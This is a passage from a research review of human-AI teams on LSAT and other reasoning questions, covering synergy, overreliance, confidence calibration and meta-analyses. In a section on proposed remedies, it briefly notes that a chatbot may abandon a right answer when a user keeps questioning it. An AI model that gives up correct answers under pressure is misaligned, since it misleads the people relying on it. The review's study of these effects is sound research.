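People working with Llama scored higher overall than either people alone or Llama alone, even against the free-text baseline. They beat Llama alone by about five points when they used it from the start and by about nine when they first answered on their own, with an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in each lead. This meets the definition of synergy, and the nine-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

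The results by subject show where the lead came from. The team scores here are for people who went straight to the AI, and the solo AI scores are for free text.

| | People alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
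| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral questions | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

Most of the lead that people with Llama had over Llama alone came from the moral questions, on which Llama did badly and people did well. But people alone did better on those questions than people with Llama. Without the moral questions, the lead falls to less than one point for people who went straight to the AI, and to about four for those who answered before consulting it.

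Dividing the questions between people and Llama would have worked about as well as conversation. If people had answered the moral questions alone and Llama had answered the rest alone, the combined score would have been about 70 per cent. People who talked to Llama averaged 69 or 73 per cent, depending on whether they answered first. In the group that averaged 73 per cent, conversation may have improved on this division of labour, especially in physics, where people who answered first scored 73 per cent against Llama's 62 (p = 0.07).

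The moral questions were the only subject on which people working with GPT-4o scored higher than both people alone and GPT-4o alone, and neither difference was statistically significant. They were also the only subject on which GPT-4o did better when it answered with just a letter. It scored 80 per cent that way, about the same as people working with it.

### Riedl and Weidmann's model

The average scores cannot show whether someone did well because of their own ability, easy questions or good use of the AI. Riedl and Weidmann separate these factors with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together.

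The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50 per cent chance of a right answer, and log-odds of 1 mean about 73 per cent. For a person working alone,

log-odds of a right answer = *θ* − *β*

where *θ* is the person's solo ability and *β* is the question's difficulty. For the same person working with an AI,

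log-odds of a right answer = *κ* − (*β* + *γ*)

where *κ* is the person's ability when working with the AI and *γ* is the change in the question's difficulty once an AI is available.

Suppose someone with a solo ability of 0.5 faces a question with a difficulty of 1. Their log-odds of answering correctly are −0.5, a 38 per cent chance. If their ability with the AI is 1.5 and the AI lowers the question's difficulty to 0.7, their log-odds rise to 0.8 and their chance to 69 per cent, a gain of 31 percentage points.

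Many people answered each question, so the model can estimate the question's difficulty fairly well. It has much less information about each person, who answered only three questions alone in the first phase. It therefore pulls individual estimates towards the average, and Riedl and Weidmann draw conclusions only about the whole group.

To compare the two AIs, they split *κ* into a part for the person and a part for the AI model. They estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16, though the intervals for the two estimates overlap. The estimates in their 2025 version were larger, at 29 and 23 points. Simple averages from Chang and colleagues' results show smaller gains of 20 points with GPT-4o and 9 or 12 with Llama.

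These gains measure augmentation, so the claim of synergy depends on whether teams beat the AI alone and on how teams did on the questions the AI got wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann also take the gain with Llama as a sign of synergy, because Llama scored below the typical person. It did so when it answered with only a letter, scoring 39 per cent. When it answered in free text, it scored slightly higher than unaided people, so some of the gain could have come from people adopting its answers.

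### Questions that the AI could not solve alone

To test whether people were only copying the AI, Riedl and Weidmann divided the questions by whether the participant's AI, working alone, solved them more than half the time. On questions the AI solved half the time or less, where copying should not have helped, people's log-odds of answering correctly still rose by 0.80 when they worked with it, enough to take someone from a 50 to a 69 per cent chance of being right. On the other questions, the rise was 1.40, or from 50 to 80 per cent. People who gained more on one group of questions also tended to gain more on the other (a correlation of 0.80).

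This is not strong evidence, because Riedl and Weidmann judged which questions the AI could not solve by its accuracy when it answered with only a letter. Letting the models write freely cut GPT-4o's error rate from 29 to 13 per cent and Llama's from 61 to 36. The AI must therefore have been able to solve many of those questions in conversation, and people could have done better on them by accepting its answers. In Chang and colleagues' pilot studies, when people changed a wrong answer to a right one after using the chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63 of 66 cases.

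The same problem weakens the contrast that Riedl and Weidmann draw with the 2021 experiment, in which people did worse with the AI on every LSAT item it got wrong. Participants in 2021 saw a wrong answer on those items, whereas in the conversations the AI may have given the right answer to a question that counted as unsolved.

Riedl and Weidmann offer a second test, based on the participants who answered each question alone before using the AI. They looked at 1,395 cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI working alone was right, but not both. Someone who kept their own answer 60 per cent of the time, regardless of which was right, would keep 60 per cent of their own right answers and adopt 40 per cent of the AI's right answers, for a total of 100 per cent. The actual rates added up to 147 per cent, so people seem to have been selective.

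But this test also used letter-only accuracy. If the AI agreed with a person's right answer in the conversation, the person could keep it without being selective. Riedl and Weidmann still find an excess of about 45 points after adjusting for uncertainty in how they coded the AI's correctness. They also argue that the solo score is a conservative proxy, because the conversation probably carries more information. That may be true for their overall measure of shared information, but the extra information could simply be a right answer from the AI, so it does not help show that people did more than adopt right answers.

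### A test with the free-text scores

Their strongest test avoids this problem by using free-text accuracy. They estimated how likely each person and each AI were to solve a given question alone. In cases where both had less than a 50 per cent chance, teams beat whichever partner was more likely to be right by 4.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 8.1). People whose skill at working with AI was one standard deviation above average were right 7 percentage points more often than an ideal team that succeeds whenever either partner would have succeeded alone, though the interval for that estimate starts at only 0.2.

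This suggests that some conversations produced right answers that neither partner would have reached alone. Riedl and Weidmann report this result only for questions that were hard for both partners. Neither partner would get many of these right alone, so working together could not lose many right answers. The overall scores show that people with GPT-4o lost more on other questions than they gained on these.

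### Does conversation just give the AI more attempts?

The solo score is an average over single replies, while a participant could ask again. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a question on each independent attempt, it has a 66 per cent chance of solving it at least once in three. A person still has to recognise the right answer, which would be a real contribution. But a model can also answer the same question several times and choose its most common answer without help. Neither paper reports this baseline, although it could be calculated from the 50 recorded runs per question.

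Repeated attempts probably explain only a small part of the results. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a right answer on questions the AI answered correctly less than 10 per cent of the time in free text. The AI gave the right answer in 49 per cent of those conversations with GPT-4o and 43 per cent with Llama. It started with a wrong or unclear answer and later gave the right one in only about 10 per cent of them. More often, the wording of the person's prompt may have helped, or the AI may have been lucky. Where the AI never gave the right answer, some people will have worked it out themselves and others will have guessed it from the four options.

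Longer conversations do not seem to help much in general. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who used an AI on medical cases exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, and the number of messages did not predict how well they did. They scored below the best models alone and left many of the AI's appropriate recommendations out of their answers.

Conversation can also make the AI's answers worse. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 of participants' wrong final answers to questions that GPT-4o had solved in all 50 of its free-text runs. GPT-4o had given the participant the right answer in only 36 per cent of those cases, no clear answer in 43 per cent and a wrong answer in 21 per cent. In most of these conversations, the participant had not typed the question accurately, often leaving out information the AI needed.

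The ban on pasting is therefore probably part of the reason people scored lower than GPT-4o. Participants in the LSAT studies had a button for copying the problem, and people in this experiment might have scored closer to GPT-4o with one. But removing the ban would not by itself have put them ahead, because copying every reply would only match GPT-4o's score.

### Solo questions always came first

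Everyone worked alone before using the chatbot, so practice could have raised their scores with AI, or tiredness could have lowered them. Riedl and Weidmann checked this with the participants who answered a second set of questions alone before consulting the AI on them. They did slightly worse in the second solo phase than in the first, which points to tiredness. If so, the main estimates slightly understate how much the AI helped. The order matters less for the comparison with the AI alone, since any effect of tiredness appears small and does not apply to the models.

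### A separate ability to work with AI

Riedl and Weidmann have evidence that working with AI is a distinct ability, and it holds whether or not teams beat GPT-4o. A statistical model with separate abilities for solo work and work with AI predicted held-out answers clearly better than one with a single ability per person. The two abilities correlated at 0.34 in the full data and 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone. The second figure is probably closer to the truth because it rests on twice as many solo answers. Even at a correlation of 0.79, the top of its interval, solo ability would leave 38 per cent of the variation in ability with AI unexplained.

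People with low solo ability gained the most, and gains were largest on the hardest questions. Variance in ability was 59 per cent lower when people worked with AI, a fall of about 35 per cent in standard deviation. Some of this narrowing may be because strong participants had limited room to improve on a multiple-choice test.

The ability to work with AI also helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. Riedl and Weidmann point out that this would be surprising if the skill were mainly correcting the AI's mistakes. The skill may be more about getting a capable model to produce a good answer and then accepting it.

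Riedl and Weidmann suggest that theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or intends, is part of this skill. They had GPT-4.1 rate each participant's messages for signs of it, such as giving the AI information it lacked or asking it to check a doubtful step. People with higher ratings did better with AI, while the link with their solo scores was weaker and could have been chance. But the interval for the difference between the two links ran from 0.02, which is close to no difference, to 1.26. Riedl and Weidmann also acknowledge that a well-written prompt might earn a high rating even if the writer didn't use theory of mind. The similarity of people's messages to the wording of the original question was a much stronger predictor of good replies from the AI.

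## Why people seldom correct the AI's mistakes

People who solve logic problems with a chatbot often give it the problem and accept its answer. Those who want to check the answer can't rely much on their own confidence, because they feel almost as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. People also tend to overestimate the chatbot's accuracy, which makes checking seem hardly worth the effort.

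### How people used the chatbot

At the end of the first 2025 study with GPT-4o, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to describe how they had used ChatGPT. They classed 59 per cent (145 of 246) as relying heavily on it, typically by pasting in each question and accepting the answer without querying it. Another 22 per cent used it to check answers they had worked out themselves, and 13 per cent described it as a partner. The rest gave unclear descriptions or did not find it useful.

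The preprint's figures aren't reliable enough to show which approach worked best. It gives an average score of 13.302 for the 17 people in the last group, which is impossible for 17 whole-number scores, though possible for the 53 people who used ChatGPT as a check. The average for the 145 heavy users, 13.0, is arithmetically possible. It is about two thirds of a mark below ChatGPT alone, so some of them probably overruled ChatGPT more often than they reported, or sent it incomplete questions.

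According to Aalto University, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. That is hard to reconcile with the preprint's figures for the first study, in which participants sent 11,944 messages for 4,920 answers, an average of 2.4 per answer. A few long conversations could explain the difference, but if 80 per cent of the answers took a single message, the rest must have averaged about eight. The university's statement also covers the second study, where people may have behaved differently.

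About three quarters of the messages were copies or near copies of the question. The other 3,074 included greetings, requests for clarification and questions about particular options. People asked ChatGPT something in their own words on at most 62 per cent of problems, a figure that assumes each of these messages belonged to a different problem. The university may therefore be right that people often took the answer without questioning it, even if it is wrong about the number of messages.

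In the 2026 study, Fernandes and colleagues sorted similar descriptions from the two groups that saw some of the model's reasoning.

| How people used the model | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| As their main source of answers | 35% | 28% |
| To help them reason through the problem | 31% | 39% |
| To compare its reasoning with their own | 21% | 29% |
| Found the trace a burden | 10% | – |
| Unclear | – | 5% |

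People who saw the full trace seem to have delegated more, but differences of this size could be due to chance, and the two groups used different models. The categories also differ from those used in 2025, so the lower percentages don't show that people had become more careful. Fernandes and colleagues call it genuine synergy when people compare the model's reasoning with their own, but by Vaccaro and colleagues' definition, these people would also have to score higher than both people alone and the model alone.

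### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

What people write about their habits may not match what they do when the AI is wrong. To observe this directly, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, secretly instructed a chatbot to give wrong answers to some problems. They adapted the problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In an invented example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people's first thought is that the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

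In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved seven problems alone, and 238 others could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. People consulted it on just over half of the problems. They followed its advice 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

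People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was instructed to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was instructed to answer wrongly. Both chatbot figures include problems on which people never opened the chat. As in the 2021 LSAT experiment, people did worse with access to wrong advice than with no advice.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, in which people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help them think. The results fit that description, since people could have caught the wrong answer to the notebook problem with one line of addition. But people who worked alone got more than half the problems wrong, so they must often have skipped such checks even without AI. The scores also don't show whether people never read the chatbot's justification or read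 it carefully and found it convincing.

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that following the chatbot may have been reasonable. Participants had no reason to expect it to be wrong half the time, and chatbots probably get such questions right far more often in ordinary use. The wrong answers were also the ones people were most likely to think of themselves, so the chatbot often confirmed a mistake they were already inclined to make. On LSAT problems, an AI's errors may not match people's so closely.

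Lack of time does not seem to be the main reason people followed wrong advice. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per problem lowered accuracy, but people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72 per cent) as without it (75 per cent). In both experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often in the first experiment, but intelligence did not predict how often people followed the chatbot in the second.

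People also struggle to resist wrong advice on problems closer to the LSAT. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice problems from ReClor, a public collection of logical reasoning questions. Participants answered each problem alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The researchers set the advice to be right on four of every six problems and paid participants 10 pence for each right answer. Participants' final answers were right 56.9 per cent of the time, about ten percentage points below the advice's accuracy.

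He and colleagues don't report a correction rate in these terms, but their averages show how high it could have been. People's final answers matched the advice 66.5 per cent of the time and were correct 9.6 points less often. An answer that matches correct advice is also correct, so the whole difference must come from the third of problems on which the advice was wrong. On those problems, people must have chosen the recommended wrong answer about 29 points more often than the right one (3 × 9.6). Since the two shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent, the correction rate was at most 36 per cent.

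### Almost as sure of wrong answers as of right ones

To correct the AI's mistakes without changing its right answers, people need some sense of which answers to doubt. In all three of their LSAT experiments, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. From these ratings they calculated the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

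Suppose someone gives confidence ratings of 90, 80 and 60 to three right answers, and 85 and 60 to two wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher rating in three pairs (90 against 85, 90 against 60, and 80 against 60) and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 3.5/6, or 0.58. Participants' actual AUCs were similar.

| | Average AUC | Confidence in right answers minus confidence in wrong ones |
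|---|---|---|
| 2025, first study, with GPT-4o | 0.62 | 5.5 points |
| 2025, second study, with GPT-4o | 0.62 | 3.4 points |
| 2025, second study, without AI | 0.61 | 4.5 points |
| 2026, answer only | 0.59 | 6.5 points |
| 2026, summary | 0.59 | 6.2 points |
| 2026, full trace | 0.56 | 4.7 points |

The second 2025 study has the most useful comparison, because it includes people who worked without AI. Their AUC was almost the same as that of people who used ChatGPT, so people were bad at sensing their errors even without ChatGPT, and it does not seem to have made them worse. But ChatGPT did raise confidence in general. People who used it gave their wrong answers an average confidence rating of 82.6, higher than the 77.6 that unaided people gave their right ones.

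An AUC of 0.62 is little help in finding mistakes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone has 13 right answers and seven wrong ones, and rechecks the five they feel least sure of. If their confidence in right and in wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, about 2.4 of those five will be wrong, compared with 1.75 if they had picked five at random. More than half of the five are still right, so changing them all would lower the person's score slightly even if every wrong answer were corrected.

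These ratings concern people's final answers, after they had decided whether to accept what ChatGPT told them, so they only indirectly measure how well people judged its replies. Individual participants' AUCs are also unreliable, because each person gave only about seven wrong answers. In the first study, 36 of the 246 people had an AUC no better than 0.5, but chance alone could produce that many low values even if everyone's true AUC were 0.62. Fernandes and colleagues suggest instead that these people's confidence was useless or even misleading.

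### Guessing too high

Participants also guessed how many problems they had got right in total. Overestimation is the guess minus the actual score.

| Out of 20 problems | Average guess | Average score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 16.50 | 12.98 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 17.13 | 13.31 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI | 13.62 | 9.71 | 3.91 |

In the second study, ChatGPT raised people's scores and their guesses of those scores by about the same amount, so overestimation hardly changed. Both groups were recent and were promised the same bonus for an accurate guess, and Fernandes and colleagues found no clear difference in bias between them. This does not support the claim in the title of Aalto University's announcement that using AI makes us overestimate our performance. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from the first study, where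 they estimated that the upward bias with AI was about twice as large as in the unaided group from 2019.

Using a statistical model, Fernandes and colleagues found the usual Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most, among people working without AI, but not among those using ChatGPT in either study. ChatGPT users who scored 13 or less in the first study still overestimated by more than those who scored 16, but that would be expected if nearly everyone guessed about 17 whatever their score. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have made people similar in skill while leaving them unaware of how well they did.

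In the 2026 study, people in every group guessed that they had solved about eight of the ten problems, but the groups' average scores were between 5.5 and 6.2. The full-trace group overestimated most, by 2.4 problems, but only because it scored lowest. Much of the overestimation probably occurred because the study used problems that GPT-5 often gets wrong. On an ordinary LSAT, someone who copied GPT-5's answers and guessed that eight out of ten were right would underestimate their score.

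People who overrate their own performance might be expected to overrule the AI more often, rather than accept more of its mistakes, and He and colleagues report this pattern. On the first six problems, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32 per cent of disagreements, compared with 53 per cent for people who guessed their score correctly. However, the result is partly circular, because rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, and a lower score makes the same guess count as an overestimate.

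People's opinion of the AI may matter more. After the first 2025 study, participants guessed that they would have solved 11.6 problems without ChatGPT and that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 without them. ChatGPT actually averaged 13.65. A few impossible guesses above 20 seem to have affected the 17.7 average, but two groups with no sign of such guesses averaged 17.7 and 18.0. People therefore overrated ChatGPT by about four problems, roughly as much as they overrated their joint score.

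If ChatGPT had solved 17.7 out of 20 problems, as people believed, they would have been right to leave its answers alone. To beat it, they would have had to correct its wrong answers at 7.7 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones. At ChatGPT's actual accuracy, 2.15 times was enough. Nobody has shown that this belief caused the low correction rate, but it would make checking seem like a waste of time.

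### Does knowing about AI help?

Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical skill with it. In both 2025 studies, people who claimed more technical understanding guessed higher scores for themselves but did not score higher. Technical understanding correlated with overestimation at 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, so it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how much people overestimated their scores.

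The data don't establish that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the university's announcement that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People who rate their own AI literacy generously on a questionnaire may also guess their test scores generously. In the 2026 study, people who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking more carefully also overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.18). The unaided group in the second 2025 study did not fill in the literacy questionnaire, so it is unclear whether the link has anything to do with using AI. A test of what people know about AI would be better evidence than their self-ratings.

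### Remedies that researchers have tested

The remedy with the clearest effect combined money with feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had got it right. Another 212 people got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Both groups could consult the chatbot on every problem except one.

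| Share of right answers | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for the others. With the chatbot available, they answered 63.3 per cent of the problems correctly, well above the chatbot's own rate of about 50 per cent but no better than the 64.2 per cent that people in the same condition achieved alone. The bonus and feedback seem to have made people better at the problems generally, but the experiment can't show which of the two was responsible.

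People's lead over the chatbot also depended on how weak the chatbot was. The figures in the table imply that people corrected 45.5 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 19 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, people working with an AI that is right more than about 70 per cent of the time would score lower than the AI alone.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer is popular but has had mixed results. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment had to answer first and still scored ten points below the AI's advice. Those in Bo and colleagues' experiment also answered first and scored about four points below it. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may have helped, but not enough to match the advice. Chang and colleagues compared the two orders and found no difference with GPT-4o. With Llama, both groups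 beat the model alone, and people who answered first beat it by about four points more, a difference that could be due to chance.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three methods known as cognitive forcing functions: requiring people to give their own answer first, showing advice only when they asked for it, and making them wait before it appeared. According to He and colleagues, these methods reduced overreliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, more than simple explanations did. Reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily raise the team's score above the AI's, because someone who rejects every answer has no overreliance but also loses every right answer they could not have found alone. Showing advice only on request is evidently not enough by itself, because the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments chose when to open the chat and still followed most of the wrong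 advice they got.

He and colleagues also tested a tutorial. Between the two sets of six problems, half the participants worked through four more with feedback, which gave the right answer and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The AI gave misleading advice on two of the four, so people could see that it made mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their score on the first set, the average error in their guess fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14 on the second. Some of that improvement was probably due to chance, since people selected for a bad first guess tend to make a better second one.

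The tutorial did not significantly raise accuracy on the second set. People who had overestimated themselves improved from 46 to 51 per cent, while those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73 to 55 per cent. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group feel superior to the AI. A simpler explanation is that many of them had beaten their own estimates on the first set through luck that did not last. Highlighting the passages that the AI weighted most heavily did not significantly change accuracy either.

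Explanations have worked better in at least one other setting. In two experiments in *Knowing (not) to know*, experts made predictions for pay and could delegate any of them to an AI. Explanations of how the AI made its predictions helped the experts judge their own accuracy better. This might help people decide when to defer to an AI, but the tasks were not logic problems. On LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5's comments on every option remain the most promising explanations, though only 20 students saw them.

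By contrast, offering people money for accurate guesses has not reduced overestimation. People who used ChatGPT overestimated slightly more in the second 2025 study, which offered such a bonus, than in the first, which did not.

### Remedies that researchers have only proposed

These experiments did not test several other suggestions. Fernandes and colleagues propose showing people how uncertain the AI is and prompting them to reflect on their performance after a task. In the 2026 paper, they suggest that the interface could display the question "What do you think?" while the model is still working, so that people form a view before they read its reasoning. The answer button in the full-trace display was meant to serve a similar purpose, but participants rarely mentioned it in their comments. A direct question that requires a written reply might work better, because people can press a button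 without thinking about the problem.

In Aalto University's announcement, Daniela da Silva Fernandes suggests that the AI could ask users to explain their reasoning further, and Welsch suggests encouraging or requiring several prompts per question. Researchers could easily test the second idea by randomly assigning people to send either one message or at least three. But extra prompts could backfire, because a chatbot may abandon a right answer when a user keeps questioning it.

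## What happens when the AI is the stronger partner

When an AI is better at a task than people are, people who work with it usually score lower than it does alone. Most of the evidence for this comes from tasks other than the LSAT. It matters for the LSAT because leading chatbots now get about 98 or 99 per cent of the logical reasoning questions right, so a person working with one has very few errors to correct and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

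### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Many tested several kinds of AI help or used several measures of performance, so the analysis included 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

The experiments used different units, such as the percentage of right answers or the error in a predicted house price. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues calculated Hedges' *g*:

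*g* = (team's average − better partner's average) / standard deviation of the scores

The effect size, *g*, includes a correction for small experiments. A *g* of 0 means the team tied with the better partner, and a positive *g* means the team did better than that partner, which is called synergy. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

On average, teams did slightly worse than the better partner alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). People in the first 2025 LSAT study happened to fall short of GPT-4o by the same amount. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 means that about 59 per cent of people working with the AI score below the better partner's average. Teams often did better than people alone, with an average *g* of +0.64.

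Although this average was negative, the results varied widely. Of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, teams beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44 per cent.

### Which partner was stronger

Much of the variation depended on whether the AI or the person was better at the task alone.

| | Comparisons | Average *g* against the better partner |
|---|---|---|
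| AI stronger | 249 | −0.54 |
| Person stronger | 121 | +0.46 |

When the AI was stronger, teams scored 0.74 standard deviations above people alone and 0.54 below the AI alone. Very roughly, working with the AI closed 60 per cent of the gap between people's own scores and the AI's. In the two 2025 LSAT studies, people working with GPT-4o closed 84 and 91 per cent of the gap, more than is usual with a stronger partner.

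Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging which of the AI's answers to trust. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was four points below the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, people could beat it on either only by correcting its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones. They did so only when classifying birds, which they knew more about than fake reviews.

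The experiments in the earlier sections fit the same pattern. The table gives differences in percentage points and leaves out the 2026 study, which had no unaided group. For the mathematics, physics and moral questions, it uses the AI's free-text score and the scores of people who went straight to the AI.

| AI and questions | AI's lead over people alone | Team's lead over the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, physics and moral questions | 3 | +5 |
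| 2021 classifier, LSAT | 7 | +4 |
| GPT-4o, LSAT, second 2025 study | 20 | −2 |
| GPT-4o, LSAT, first 2025 study | 21 | −3 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics, physics and moral questions | 29 | −9 |

These experiments differ in many other ways, so five results can't establish that the AI's lead caused the teams to lose. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, because the ratio a team must exceed rises with the AI's accuracy.

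### Decisions, creative work and chatbots

Results also varied by type of task. Teams had an average *g* of −0.27 on decision tasks, in which people chose between options or gave a number, and +0.19 on creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. This difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, because it was based on only 34 comparisons. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of creative tasks, also found small but consistent gains when people worked with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

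LSAT problems are decision tasks, but the average for decision tasks may be too pessimistic for them. The losses came mainly from tasks with two options (*g* = −0.53) or a numerical answer (−0.81). Tasks with several categories to choose from, which are more like the LSAT, averaged +0.11, with an interval that included zero.

Few of these experiments can have used chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and their categories of AI do not include chatbots. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, the experimenters controlled the recommendations themselves instead of using a working AI.

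The same researchers' newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, includes only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one, which it describes as largely non-generative. Across 54 experiments, it found that teams did worse on average than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18), a slightly larger loss than in the earlier meta-analysis. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. The two meta-analyses' intervals overlap considerably, so the difference is not evidence that people work worse with chatbots than with older AI. But the newer result is a reason to doubt the steady improvement hinted at in the earlier data, where the average rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023.

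AI agents found the papers for *AutoAnalysis* and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions to include or exclude papers based on their full text, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked. Mistakes about individual papers are therefore likely, but they would reverse the result only if they were common and tended to bias it in the same direction.

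### Would feedback help?

People may do badly with a stronger AI partly because experiments give them little chance to learn when to trust it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, people had no practice, worked through about 30 cases in one session and got no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

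| Average *g* against the better partner | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Comparisons in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn which explanations to believe. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations, and the intervals for both averages with feedback include zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else may explain the better results in the experiments with feedback. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

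The LSAT evidence is mixed. Participants in the 2021 experiment could tell after each question whether they had been right, and they beat the AI. But explanations did not improve their scores, even though they should have if feedback makes explanations useful.

Feedback would teach people much less about a current chatbot. If the chatbot gets 99.1 per cent of questions right, the chance that it makes no mistakes on 20 questions is

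0.991²⁰ ≈ 0.83

About five in six participants would therefore never see the chatbot fail. They would learn that copying its answers works, which could raise their score to match the chatbot's, but not which answers to doubt. In three studies with data on each question, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from.

### How well chatbots now do on the LSAT

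In 2023, GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT (the maximum is 180), which put it at the 88th percentile of test takers. Ku tested models from 2025 and found that the best of them make almost no mistakes. The table gives the share of logical reasoning questions that the six larger models got right.

| Model | Official test, April 2025 (50 questions) | Ten older tests (633 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 99.1% |
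| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 92% | 92.9% |

The older tests give more precise scores because they have many more questions. Some of those questions may have been in the models' training data, which would make the scores too high. But the official test came out after the models' training cutoff, and most of the models did about as well on it. Newer models have replaced several of the ones tested, and the newer ones are probably at least as accurate.

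Current models would presumably also do very well on ReClor, the problem set that He and colleagues used. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes ReClor as four-option questions from tests such as the GMAT and the LSAT. The questions have been public since 2020, however, so a high score on them would be weaker evidence of reasoning than a high score on a new LSAT.

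By contrast, the AIs in the main LSAT experiments with human participants scored between 50 and 68 per cent on the problems used.

### How rarely a person may spoil a right answer

An AI that is right 98 or 99 per cent of the time is very hard for a team to beat. The table shows the ratio of correction rate to spoiling rate that the team must exceed to do so. The last column gives the spoiling rate at which the team would only tie with the AI, assuming that people correct 44 per cent of its errors, as they did in 2021.

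| AI and questions | AI's solo accuracy | Ratio the team must exceed | Spoiling rate for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, selected problems, 2026 | 50% | 1 | 44% |
| 2021 classifier | 65% | 1.9 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 68% | 2.15 | 21% |
| GPT-5, official test | 98% | 49 | 0.9% |
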